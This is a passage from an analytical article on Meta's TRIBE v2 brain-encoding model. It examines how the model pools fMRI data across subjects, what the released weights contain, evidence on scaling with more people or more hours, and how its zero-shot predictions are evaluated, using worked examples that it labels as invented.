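The layer never learns an average of all 25 people, though, because no film or story was used in all four studies. For a sitcom with dialogue, it learns the average of four people in Montréal. For spoken stories, it learns mainly from eight people in Texas, three of whom supplied most of the hours. The transformer can easily distinguish a sitcom from a podcast, so the layer doesn't have to represent one typical brain for both. The "average subject" is better understood as several small group averages stored in one set of weights, linked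 by whatever common patterns the network learned.

### How much each study counts

The four *Friends* viewers could also dominate the shared network, depending on how Meta weighted the recordings. The README for Meta's code, *TRIBE v2* on Hugging Face, lists "subject weighting" among the functions of one file, so Meta wrote code for it. But the paper mentions no weights, and the released configuration has no setting for them.

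The configuration sets the loss function to return every squared error separately instead of their average. A program needs the separate errors to give some people or studies more weight, but they are also useful for other purposes, such as skipping missing data, so the setting isn't evidence that Meta used such weights.

The choice of weighting could make a large difference. With no weighting, every 100-second window counts equally, so a study's influence is proportional to its hours of data. The next table compares this with two simple alternatives.

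| Dataset | Every window equal | Every person equal | Every study equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | 59.5% | 16% | 25% |
| Lebel2023 | 19.0% | 32% | 25% |
| BOLD Moments | 13.7% | 40% | 25% |
| Wen2017 | 7.8% | 12% | 25% |

Weighting every person equally would give the most influence to BOLD Moments, whose participants spent nearly half their time looking at a blank screen. Weighting every window equally seems a more sensible default and is the simplest reading of the paper, but it would make the typical response depend heavily on four people who are very familiar with *Friends*.

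### Fitting hundreds of new people

Meta later fine-tuned the model on people in the test datasets, which required new output layers. For the 321 people in Narratives, layers of the original size would have

$$321 \times 23.6\ \text{million} \approx 7.6\ \text{billion}$$

weights. At four bytes each, they take up 30 gigabytes. Training needs about four times as much memory, because it also has to store each weight's gradient, which shows how to adjust the weight, and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Meta trained the model on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes.

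d'Ascoli and colleagues solved this with a low-rank factorisation, which approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. They start from a layer they call $L_{avg}$, presumably the unseen-subject layer, and split it into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part condenses the transformer's 1,152 numbers into 128. The personal part then has 128 weights per vertex:

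$$\hat{y}_{s,v}(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{128} u_{s,j,v}\,z_j(t), \qquad z_j(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{1152} a_{j,k}\,h_k(t)$$

Here the weights $a_{j,k}$ are the same for everyone and the weights $u_{s,j,v}$ belong to one person. The constant terms are left out.

| | Full output layers | Rank-128 version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | None | 147,456 |
| Weights per person | 23.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Total for 321 people | 7.6 billion | 842 million |

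The personal weights start out the same for everyone, then diverge as training adapts them to each person's recordings. The shared network also changes during fine-tuning, because Meta does not freeze any of its weights.

The approximation limits each person's predicted response to a mixture of 128 patterns over time, and it loses any detail in the original layer that doesn't fit them. This may not matter much for the wide datasets, whose recordings are too brief to fit many millions of weights per person anyway. The paper doesn't report how much the approximation reduces accuracy.

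### Two other ways to pool brains

Hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, matches brains by their responses instead of their anatomy. Several people watch the same film. An algorithm then looks for a way to recombine each person's voxels so that everyone's activity lines up from moment to moment. In a simple version, $X_i$ is a table of person $i$'s responses, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and $M$ is a common reference. The algorithm chooses the rotation $R_i$ that minimises

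$$\lVert X_i R_i - M \rVert^2$$

If voxel 1 responds to faces and voxel 2 responds to speech in one person, and the reverse is true in another, the rotation swaps the second person's voxels.

The method uses no features from an AI model, so it can find shared responses that no existing model explains. But row 300 has to correspond to the same moment of the same film for everyone. d'Ascoli and colleagues call this need for shared stimuli the main difference from TRIBE v2. Hyperalignment could match the four *Friends* viewers to one another, or the eight story listeners, but it couldn't connect the two groups. TRIBE v2 connects them through the features, which it can compute for any film or story.

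The universal encoder in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, by Beliy, Irani and colleagues, also doesn't require people to have seen the same images. Its shared network takes the features of an image and a voxel's own list of learned numbers, called a voxel embedding, and predicts that voxel's response. Voxels in different people can have similar embeddings wherever they are in the brain, so the brains don't have to be aligned or have the same number of voxels.

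TRIBE v2's output weights are similar to the universal encoder's embeddings, since the 1,152 weights for one vertex in one person also describe what that vertex responds to. The rank-128 factorisation reduces them to 128, which makes them look even more like an embedding. However, TRIBE v2 multiplies these weights by the transformer's outputs and adds up the results, whereas the universal encoder's shared network can combine an embedding with the image in more complicated ways.

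| Method | What people share | What belongs to each person | What a new person must watch or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperalignment | A common response space | A transformation into that space | The same stimulus as the others |
| Universal encoder | A network that combines images with voxel embeddings | An embedding for each voxel | Any set of images |
| TRIBE v2 | Everything up to the output layer | An output layer | Any film or story, or nothing for a typical response |

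The universal encoder might therefore make better use of a new person's data, but it was built for still images and the visual cortex. Nobody has published a comparison of the three methods on the same recordings.

### What Meta released

In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey reported that the released checkpoint, the file of trained weights, holds no weights for individual participants. They found that the model's predictions for the four *Friends* viewers were bit-for-bit identical. They attribute this to training with "subject averaging" and cite the average_subjects setting, which they found switched on.

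They are right about the contents of the file. It is 708.9 million bytes, enough for 177.2 million numbers at four bytes each. Adding up the weights in the released design shows what fits. A transformer of this width has $12 \times 1{,}152^2$ weights per layer. According to a description of the model's structure on Docs.rs, the released output stage has a shared layer that expands the 1,152 numbers to 2,048 and a second layer that turns those into 20,484 predictions.

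| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Projections and position codes | 5.4 million |
| Eight transformer layers | 127.4 million |
| Shared layer, 1,152 to 2,048 | 2.4 million |
| One output layer, 2,048 to 20,484 | 42.0 million |
| Total | 177.2 million |

The file's size matches a network with only one output layer. With all 26 output layers, it would be about 4.9 gigabytes. The third-party conversion on Hugging Face also lists only one subject, the average one.

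However, Sahu and Pandey's account of the training conflicts with the released configuration file, which lists all 25 participants by name or number, sets subject dropout to 0.1 and has average_subjects switched off. Facebook Research describes average_subjects as a setting that makes a trained model use the dropout subject's weights for every prediction. It doesn't average anyone's data during training.

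Meta most likely trained all 26 output layers and then removed 25 of them before the release. This would also explain why Sahu and Pandey found the number of subjects set to zero in the loaded model. In the code quoted by Docs.rs, zero subjects plus subject dropout gives exactly one output layer, and switching on average_subjects selects it. Sahu and Pandey probably mistook the settings for running the released file for the training settings.

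The distinction affects their explanation of the YouTube result, which is that a group-trained encoder averages away individual differences. They cite the missing weights as a sign of how completely it does so, but the absence of those weights shows only what Meta left out of the file. During training, about 90% of the windows went through a participant's own layer. Their argument still applies to the predictions they tested, because those came from the average layer.

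The release differs from the paper in several other ways:

| | Paper | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject embedding | Yes | No |
| Layers after the transformer | One, different for each person | A shared layer, then the output layer |
| Llama 3.2 feature width | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| V-JEPA 2 feature width | 1,280 | 1,408 |
| Windows per training step | 16 | 8 |
| Early stopping | After three passes without improvement | Not set |
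| Locations predicted | Cortex and deeper structures | Cortex only |

The extra shared layer is called a "low-rank head" in the configuration, but it has 2,048 outputs and only 1,152 inputs, so it doesn't lower the rank. There is no other operation between the two layers, so together they can't represent anything a single layer couldn't. They may still train differently from a single layer, and the extra layer raises the number of weights per person from 23.6 to 42.0 million. The basic method is the same, but calculations based on the paper's shapes don't exactly describe the released file.

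For most users the missing layers make no difference. Meta's README says predictions are for the "average" subject, and the documentation for the Brain Encoding Response Generator says the model always runs this way. Users who want to study how people differ have to model those differences themselves. Sahu and Pandey trained four separate encoding models on the *Friends* recordings.

CortexLab offers two ways to adapt the model to a new person. One keeps the shared network fixed and uses ridge regression to fit a new output layer to that person's recordings, which should work with the released weights. The other uses the output layer of the training participant who best matches the new person. The only output layer in the released weights is the average one, so this method would return the same result for everyone.

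## How much pooling improves prediction

Training one network on four people's recordings together slightly improved TRIBE v1's predictions. Nobody has published the same test for TRIBE v2, so it is unknown how much the 21 additional people contribute to its accuracy.

Pooling is hard to evaluate because it usually changes several things at once. Adding Lebel2023 to Courtois NeuroMod, for example, brings in eight more people, 86 more hours of scanning and a new kind of material. If the model then predicts better, any of these could be the reason, and so could a change to the network. Meta's experiments cover some of the possible causes but not all:

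| Possible cause | Meta's experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More people | TRIBE v1 trained on four people together, or on each alone | 0.31 together, 0.29 alone |
| More hours per person | TRIBE v2 trained on more or fewer hours from the same four people | Steady rise |
| More varied datasets | None | Unknown |
| A better network | TRIBE v1 with and without its transformer | 0.31 with, 0.23 without |
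| A better network | TRIBE v2 against a linear model | TRIBE v2 scored higher |

### Four people together or apart

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v1's design by changing one part at a time and comparing the encoding scores. The full model scored 0.31. Using a separate model for each of the four people lowered the score to 0.29, and removing the transformer lowered it to 0.23.

Pooling raised the score by about 7%, and the transformer by about 35%. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the gain from pooling could be from 0.01 to 0.03. For comparison, adding sound to a version that already had video and text raised the score from 0.30 to 0.31.

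Both differences may be overestimates. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't mention adjusting the network for training on one person. A network that suits four people's data may overfit one person's, in which case a smaller one might have scored above 0.29. They also don't say what, if anything, replaced the transformer. If nothing did, the model could not combine features from different moments, which even a conventional encoding model does by using delayed copies of the features.

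*MultiFlow* (2026) lists a score of 0.2033 for ridge regression on the season of *Friends* that the Algonauts organisers held back, where TRIBE v1 scored 0.3195. Some of this gap is due to averaging rather than pooling people, because TRIBE v1's contest score came from combining the predictions of 1,000 networks, each with a different random start and many with different settings.

The four participants watched the same episodes and films, so pooling their data quadrupled the scanning hours without adding new material. For each scene, the network had four noisy responses to learn from instead of one. The experiment therefore measures how much other people's responses to the same material help, and can't show how much a model gains from the new films or stories in another dataset.

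### Why the gain may be small for people with many hours

Each *Friends* viewer contributed about 60 hours of training data after validation data was set aside. That may be enough for the model to learn most of what it could have learned from the other three viewers' recordings.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a model has to learn how strongly one vertex in one person's brain responds to faces. From $n$ hours of that person's recordings, it gets an estimate with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The true value varies from person to person, with a variance of $\tau^2$ around the group mean. If the model also knew the group mean exactly, the best combination of the two would have an expected squared error of

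$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Knowing the group mean therefore helps as much as $n_0$ extra hours of the person's own recordings, however many hours that person already has. The next table uses an invented value of five hours for $n_0$.

| Hours from the person | Who has about this much | Reduction in error from knowing the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An HCP participant | 83% |
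| 4.6 | A BOLD Moments participant | 52% |
| 60 | A *Friends* viewer | 8% |

The real benefit for the *Friends* viewers would be smaller still, because data from three other people give only a rough estimate of the group mean. $n_0$ probably differs between parts of the brain. Where people's responses are very similar, $\tau^2$ is small and other people's data are as useful as many hours of a person's own.

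A gain of 0.02 for people with 60 hours of recordings therefore doesn't rule out a much larger gain for people with five. d'Ascoli and colleagues could test this on the ten BOLD Moments participants in TRIBE v2's training data, who each have very little data. They could train the network on each participant alone and compare the scores with the pooled model's.

### TRIBE v2 against a linear model

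For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues built a stronger baseline than the usual ridge regression. They replaced the transformer with a linear convolution, which takes a weighted sum over nine time steps, and gave it the same features from the pretrained models. The linear version learned more slowly, so they trained it for up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15.

TRIBE v2 scored higher than the baseline on all four training datasets. The difference is statistically significant, though the text gives no average scores for either model. Both models used the same features, so the features can't explain the advantage. The transformer differs from the baseline in being nonlinear and in using 100 seconds of the stimulus instead of about nine. d'Ascoli and colleagues credit the nonlinearity. Testing a transformer restricted to nine seconds would show whether they are right.

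The paper's abstract mentions "several-fold improvements in accuracy" over linear models. This probably refers to a different comparison, on new people with at most an hour of training recordings each. A linear model trained from scratch on so little data is a much weaker baseline.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained the linear model both ways, on everyone together and on each person separately. It did better when trained on everyone, but they don't give the size of the gain. This is the paper's only comparison of pooled and separate training on the 25 participants. The linear model shares only two things across people, the projection of the features and the weights over time, so pooling can help even when the shared part is simple. The comparison can't show which aspect of pooling helped, because training on everyone adds people, hours and new material together.

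### What a log-linear rise means

d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained TRIBE v2 on increasing numbers of hours per participant from Courtois NeuroMod. They report that the score rose log-linearly and did not level off. In a log-linear rise, every doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. With an invented score of 0.20 at eight hours and a gain of 0.02 per doubling, the score after $h$ hours is

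$$0.20 + 0.02 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{h}{8}\right)$$

| Hours per person | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The first eight extra hours raise the correlation as much as the last 128. Going from 64 hours to 256 would take 192 more hours of scanning per person, or more than four years at the Courtois project's planned rate of 46 hour-long scans a year. Further progress can therefore be very slow even if the curve hasn't reached a plateau. The curve must also level off eventually, because noise in the recordings limits how high the correlation can go.

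This experiment varies the hours of recording and keeps the number of people at four. More hours also means more new material, since the participants watched almost everything only once.

d'Ascoli and colleagues take the curve as a sign that TRIBE v2 is especially well placed to gain as public collections of brain recordings grow. But these collections grow mainly by adding small studies of new people. The median fMRI dataset on OpenNeuro has 25 participants, according to Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026), in *Open-fMIND*. A curve based on more hours from the same four people is weak evidence about the value of adding such studies.

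### The missing experiment

D'Ascoli and colleagues ablated only TRIBE v2's inputs, removing video, audio or text. They report no experiment that leaves out a training dataset or varies the number of people. Training on Wen2017 might improve the model's predictions for silent video or make no difference, and training on the BOLD Moments soundtracks, which participants did not hear, might even make its predictions for sound worse.

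Comparing TRIBE v2's scores with TRIBE v1's doesn't show how much pooling improves prediction, because the two models predict different locations and Meta detrended only TRIBE v2's recordings. The table of contest results in the TRIBE v2 paper isn't evidence that the extra data improved the model either. Its caption is "TRIBE v2 achieves the first place", but the winning score, 0.2146, is TRIBE v1's, and the main text correctly credits an earlier version.

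Meta could run the missing experiment with little additional computing. Extracting the features took 24 hours on 128 graphics cards, but Meta has already done that and stored the results. Training the model takes about a day on one card. Four more training runs, each leaving out one dataset, would show what each dataset contributes. A fifth, on Courtois NeuroMod alone, would show what the other 21 people's recordings add to prediction for the *Friends* viewers.

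### More people or more hours

Other groups' work is mixed on whether to record a few people for many hours or many people for less time each. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found in 2023 that language encoding models improve logarithmically with the amount of fMRI training data, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026). d'Ascoli and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for their decision to train on deep datasets, which have many hours of recordings from each person. The finding is a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't by itself show that 20 hours from one person are better than one hour from each of 20 people.

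The 2026 paper gives some evidence that what a model learns from one person carries over to others. Vaidya and colleagues adjusted a speech model separately for each of three people, to predict that person's fMRI responses to 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then used the adjusted models to predict signals from electrodes on the brains of nine other people, surgical patients who had listened to a podcast. The adjustment improved these predictions slightly, reducing the power of the remaining error by 1.2% for slow changes in the signal and 0.6% for faster ones. The improvement grew logarithmically with the number of stories.

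*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the effects of adding people and adding hours of recording. Its five authors all co-wrote the TRIBE v2 paper too. The study tested decoding, the reverse of what TRIBE does, in which a model receives brain activity and has to identify features of the image the person saw. The team used eight datasets with 84 people and 498 hours of recordings from fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, and magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields.

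Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of data per person. Adding people helped little, and in two of the fMRI datasets it lowered accuracy. But none of the fMRI datasets had more than four people. In the largest dataset, which used EEG, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation by a statistically insignificant 0.004. Banville and colleagues tested each model on the people it had trained on, so the results don't show whether training on more people would improve predictions for someone new.

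*Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) disputes the conclusion about the number of people. It reports that correlation in EEG decoding of video rose by 0.0244 each time the number of people doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Its curve is nearly flat below about 50 people, so Banville and colleagues could not have detected the trend with 48. If the same were true of fMRI encoding, which nobody has shown, TRIBE v2's 25 participants would also be in the flat part of the curve.

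For people outside the training set, more participants seem to help much sooner. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs images from the fMRI recordings of new people, and compares its accuracy with 10 to 209 training participants. Accuracy rose most steeply between 10 and 25 participants and flattened between 150 and 209. This fits the calculation above, because a new person has contributed no hours of training data and the model depends entirely on what it learned from others. Each added participant also brought more recordings, though, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

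Banville and colleagues estimate that an hour in a 3-tesla scanner costs $935, so doubling the 268.7 hours from the *Friends* viewers would cost about $251,000. The same money could instead pay for an hour with each of 269 new people. The extra hours are probably the better purchase for predicting the same four viewers, but the new people might be better for predicting a typical response, especially if they watched different films.

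### Pooling many visual datasets

MOSAIC is the closest parallel to TRIBE v2's training set. Lahner, Deb and colleagues present it in *MOSAIC* (2025) as a framework for combining fMRI datasets on vision. It covers 93 people from eight datasets, with 430,007 recorded responses to 162,839 different stimuli, according to the Brain Encoding Response Generator documentation page *fmri mosaic CNN8 multihead subAll verticesVisual*. The page describes a model with the same basic design as TRIBE v2, in which a shared network feeds a separate output layer for each person. This model predicts responses only in the visual cortex, at 7,831 vertices.

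MOSAIC has almost four times as many people as TRIBE v2's training set and, on average, fewer than three responses per stimulus. That makes it well suited to an experiment missing from the TRIBE papers. Researchers could draw the same number of responses from one dataset or from eight, to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Work on the universal encoder provides evidence that pooling helps for still images, but neither that project nor MOSAIC tests whether adding fMRI recordings of people listening to podcasts helps a model predict brain responses to films.

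### Models trained on brain signals alone

Much larger fMRI collections exist, but researchers mostly use them to train a different kind of model, which receives only brain activity and no film or story. One common training method hides part of a recording and has the model fill it in. Because these models don't need a stimulus, they can also learn from people resting in the scanner. Researchers then use the learned features to predict things like age, sex or a diagnosis.

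*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) varied the training data from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings. Each increase added more people from the same 200 or more source datasets, which makes it a cleaner test of adding people than any of TRIBE's. With computation held equal, extra data helped more than a larger model on eight of twelve tasks, and the results on the other four were inconclusive. Larger models also gained more from extra data than smaller ones did. If this holds for encoding models too, the benefit of pooling depends on the network, and a test on a small linear model could underestimate that benefit.

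There is also some evidence that variety matters. Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, trained a model on between 50 and 880 people from the Human Connectome Project. Its error on new people from that project fell along a power law with an exponent of −0.01. Multiplying the number of people by 17.6 therefore reduced the error by only about 3%:

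$$17.6^{-0.01} \approx 0.97$$

On recordings from a different study, the error fell more slowly than the power law predicted. Lane and colleagues suggest that a model may need more varied data, not just more of the same kind, to work well on other studies.

Barbano and colleagues built Open-fMIND with that kind of variety. It contains recordings from 11,379 people in 322 studies, all processed the same way. They trained a model on 51,244 segments of 320 seconds each, or about 4,555 hours, ten times TRIBE v2's training total. On most tests it performed nearly as well as the same type of model trained on UK Biobank, a more uniform collection with fMRI from over 40,000 people. That suggests variety can partly compensate for having fewer people, but each result comes from a single training run.

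Pooling so many studies also creates a risk that a network will learn differences between scanners and studies instead of differences between brains. Even after the uniform processing, a simple classifier was right 60% of the time when identifying which of 268 datasets a person's recordings came from, while guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

Meta could not simply add Open-fMIND to TRIBE v2's training data. The collection contains averages for brain regions instead of values for the individual vertices that TRIBE v2 predicts, and it doesn't include the films, sounds or pictures that the participants saw and heard. For each study that used such stimuli, Meta would need to find the originals and match them to the recordings second by second.

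## Predicting people the model has never seen

D'Ascoli and colleagues used the 695 participants in the four wide datasets to test how well TRIBE v2 predicts new people's responses. In every dataset, the model's prediction matched the group-average response better than most individual scans did. This result reflects the noise in a single scan as much as the quality of the model.

### The zero-shot test

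The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a film or story and makes one prediction through the unseen-subject layer. The prediction is the same for everyone.
2. The researchers average the recordings of all the people who watched or heard it.
3. They correlate the prediction with this group-average response.
4. For comparison, they correlate each person's own recording with the average of the rest of the group.

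d'Ascoli and colleagues report a correlation near 0.4 for the Human Connectome Project (HCP) film clips, about twice the median individual's, which must therefore be near 0.2. For the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb), Narratives and *Le Petit Prince*, they state only that the model did better than most individuals, and show the scores in a chart without giving numbers.

Some people's scans matched the typical response better than the model did, so The Decoder's report that the model often matched it "better than any single person's scan" is too strong.

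### Why one scan makes a weak competitor

Suppose that at one location in the brain, 4% of the variance in each person's signal is a response that everyone shares. The other 96% is unrelated from person to person. Averaging 175 people leaves the shared part at 0.04 and shrinks the rest to 0.96/175. One more person's scan then correlates with that average at

$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.96/175}} \approx 0.19$$

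Now take a model whose prediction captures 18% of the variance in the shared response. It correlates with the shared response at √0.18, or 0.42. The average of all 176 people is 88% shared response and 12% leftover noise, so the model's score is

$$\sqrt{0.18} \times \sqrt{0.88} \approx 0.40$$

These invented percentages give almost exactly the HCP result. The model scores twice as high as the scan, even though it misses 82% of the shared response, because the scan contains the whole shared response mixed with 24 times as much variance from other sources.

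The same assumptions give the scores for other predictors, and for the harder task of predicting one person's scan:

| Predictor | Correlation with the group average | Correlation with one new person's scan |
|---|---|---|
| One other person's scan | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The model | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| A perfect prediction of the shared response | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The average of the 175 other viewers' scans would correlate with the new person's scan at 0.19, more than twice the model's 0.08. If other people have already watched a film in a scanner, their recordings predict the next viewer's scan better than the model does. In this example, the average of six people's scans tracks the shared response more closely than the model does, and the average of five is slightly worse than the model. The model is most useful for a film that nobody has watched in a scanner yet.

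The model's margin over the median individual also depends heavily on how noisy the individual scans are. In every row of the next table, the model captures 18% of the shared response, and only the shared part of each person's signal changes.

| Shared part of each person's signal | Individual's score | Model's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 4.2 |
| 4% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
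| 16% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.1 |

The same model would look four times as good as the median person in a noisy dataset and no better in a clean one, so a "twofold improvement" over the median person doesn't measure the model's quality.

d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the gap is widest in HCP, and that HCP has the best signal-to-noise ratio because of its 7-tesla scanner and its many viewers. The number of viewers does widen the gap. With only six viewers, as for most of the NNDb films, the scores in the 4% example would be 0.19 for the model and 0.08 for an individual, a difference of 0.11 instead of 0.21. But the ratio would hardly change, and cleaner individual scans should make it smaller. If the ratio really is largest in HCP, the more likely reason is that the model predicts those short clips unusually well.

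Dividing each score by the noise ceiling would make the datasets easier to compare. In the example, the ceiling is 0.94 for 176 viewers and 0.45 for six, so the model's score after division is 0.42 in both cases. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual estimates of this ceiling are too low when the recordings are from different people. They recommend giving a range instead, from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling.

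The comparison also requires leaving each person out of the average they are compared with. d'Ascoli and colleagues' caption describes it that way, though their main text mentions only "the group response". With 176 viewers, including a person's own scan would raise their score only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. With six viewers, it would raise their score from 0.08 to 0.45, and most people would then beat the model.

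### Noise and individuality

Some of the unshared 96% is a person's own reliable response rather than noise, and would appear again if they watched the film a second time. In the zero-shot comparison, that part lowers the scan's score just as head movement does.

Maier and colleagues describe each recording as a mixture of underlying signals that the stimulus evokes, plus noise. People share the signals but mix them differently. With a large enough group, a person's correlation with the average of the others approaches

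$$\sqrt{q} \times \cos\theta$$

where $q$ is the repeatable share of the variance in that person's recording and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely their mixture matches the group's, with 1 for a perfect match. Consider two invented people:

| | Repeatable share of variance, $q$ | Match with the group, $\cos\theta$ | Correlation with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person, noisy scan | 4% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
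| Unusual person, cleaner scan | 16% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Both get the same score, although the unusual person's scan contains four times as much repeatable signal. A researcher studying that person would learn much more from the scan than from a prediction of the average.

Recording the same person twice separates the two cases, and the test datasets include some repeats. HCP participants saw the same montage four times, and Nastase and colleagues list 14 people who heard the story "Pie Man" on two occasions. Meta could have used these recordings to estimate how much of a person's response is repeatable but not shared with other people, though the montage is short and hearing a story a second time differs somewhat from hearing it the first time. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no such analysis.

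Meta's announcement calls TRIBE v2 "a digital twin of human neural activity" and advertises zero-shot predictions for new subjects. The model makes the same prediction for every new subject, and the headline result measures how well that prediction matches the subjects' average response.

### Fine-tuning on up to an hour of recordings

To predict individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model for a single pass on half of each person's data, up to one hour. They compared its predictions with that person's own scans instead of the group average. Fine-tuning raised encoding scores significantly in all four datasets. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

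For most people, half the data is much less than an hour:

| Dataset | Minutes recorded per person | Minutes for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives | 27 on average | 14 |
| HCP | 61 | 30 |
| Le Petit Prince | 94–99 | 47–50 |
| NNDb | 91–148 | 46–60 |

The linear model is a weak baseline with so little data. The Narratives scanners measured the brain every 1.5 seconds, so 14 minutes gives about 550 measurements at each location. If the linear model's output layer takes 1,152 numbers, like TRIBE v2's, it has about twice as many weights as measurements at each location. d'Ascoli and colleagues mention no penalty on large weights, so a well-tuned ridge regression, which includes one, might have narrowed the gap.

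A multiple also doesn't show how good the predictions are. A fourfold gain could be a rise from 0.02 to 0.08 or from 0.05 to 0.20, and the text doesn't give the scores. The result is still a good argument for pooling data across people. Someone with half an hour of recordings from a new volunteer will almost certainly do better by starting from a model trained on other people than by training one from scratch.

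It is less clear how much the model learned about each individual. Fine-tuning changed the shared network as well as the personal output layers, so the model could also adapt to things everyone in a study has in common, such as the scanner, the preprocessing or the kind of film. One test would be to swap the output layers between viewers. If the layer fitted to one HCP viewer predicted another viewer's scans equally well, the gain would have come from adapting to HCP and not to the person. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report this test.

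D'Ascoli and colleagues also don't specify how they chose the halves. They appear to have fitted the new output layers for a whole study together, and all 176 HCP participants watched the same clips. If they held back different halves for different people, the shared network could have learned from one viewer's response to a scene and then been scored on another viewer's response to it. Using the same half of the film for everyone would avoid this problem. They kept training and validation stimuli apart when they first trained the model, so they may well have done the same here.

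### What an average leaves out

Averaging removes noise, but it also removes real differences between people's responses. Suppose that at one line of dialogue in "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", a location's activity rises by 1 in one of the two groups who heard the story with different expectations, and falls by 1 in the other. The average across the two groups is zero, so a model that predicts no response would match it exactly, even though every listener responded.

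Real differences of this kind are smaller. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* compares two groups of listeners who received different framings of a story. Both groups shared some patterns of brain activity, while the timing of others depended on the framing. The differences were modest but statistically credible. Averaging people's responses to a story therefore probably preserves most of the response and loses mainly the differences in how people interpret it.

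Averaging location by location can even cancel responses that people share. The patch that responds to faces isn't in exactly the same place in every brain, so the average shows a weaker and wider patch than individual people have. Maier and colleagues give this as a reason researchers tend to fit a separate model for each person in language areas and other higher-level regions, and average across people mainly in sensory areas.

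The unseen-subject layer also leaves out variation between people, since it produces one fixed prediction per stimulus. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compares TRIBE v2's predictions with the results of an earlier experiment, but treats the match as qualitative because a statistical test would need that variation.

This limits the use that d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest for the zero-shot predictions, which is piloting studies before anyone books a scanner. A pilot study usually has to show how many people the real study needs. For a difference $\delta$ between two conditions that varies across people with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

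$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2, the study needs about 31 people when $\sigma$ is 0.4 and about 125 when it is 0.8. TRIBE v2 can estimate $\delta$ but not $\sigma$. It can still help researchers choose stimuli, for example by predicting which of ten film clips would produce the largest difference.

### Replay peaks on YouTube

Sahu and Pandey's YouTube study, from July 2026, tested whether the predicted average response is related to viewers' behavior. For popular videos, YouTube shows a 100-point curve of how often people replay each part. Sahu and Pandey compared this curve with the root mean square of TRIBE v2's predictions over all cortical vertices for the first minute of each of 48 videos.

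Replay curves have a typical shape because people often go back to the start of a video, and predicted responses also tend to change over a clip. The researchers therefore removed a smooth trend from both before correlating them. The average correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15), and the loudness of the soundtrack correlated with the replay curves about as well, at 0.040. Using only visual, auditory, frontal or other brain areas made little difference.

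Their attempt to train a better predictor shows how easily this kind of data can mislead. They fitted a regression from the predicted brain response to the replay curve and tested it on videos left out of the fitting. It reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a predictor that ignored the brain response and used the average replay curve of the other videos. After the researchers removed the trend more thoroughly, the regression's output correlated at 0.14 with the same video's replay curve and at 0.15 with other videos' curves.

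Sahu and Pandey consider correlations above about 0.14 excluded, but they can't rule out one below 0.1. By their calculation, the data are about three times as likely if there is no effect as under a standard alternative hypothesis. The replay curves are reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9, so noise in them doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect.

Several limits come from the choice of videos and brain regions:

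- The released model covers only the cortex. Earlier studies that forecast the popularity of songs or crowdfunding projects from brain scans relied largely on the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain.
- Only the first minute of each video counts. In 29% of the videos, that minute contains fewer than ten of the 100 points on the replay curve, which means the video is more than ten minutes long.
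- All the videos were already popular, with between 80,000 and 9 billion views. That weakens a second test, in which the predicted response also failed to show which videos had more views or likes.
- People replay moments for reasons unrelated to how engaging they are, such as having missed a word.

Sahu and Pandey blame averaging, which removes individual and moment-to-moment variation. Their best evidence is that the video features fed into TRIBE v2 matched the right video's replay curve slightly better than other videos' curves (0.12 against 0.05), while the predicted brain response did not. The difference for the video features was borderline (p = 0.06).

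The argument has two weaknesses. First, a replay curve is an average over a video's viewers, so predicting it may not require individual differences. Second, the researchers did no better when they tried to include those differences. The released model has no individual weights, so they fitted separate encoding models to the four *Friends* viewers and measured how closely the four predicted responses agreed from second to second. They chose this measure because agreement between real viewers' brains has tracked audience preferences in earlier work. Its correlation with the replay curves was −0.04.

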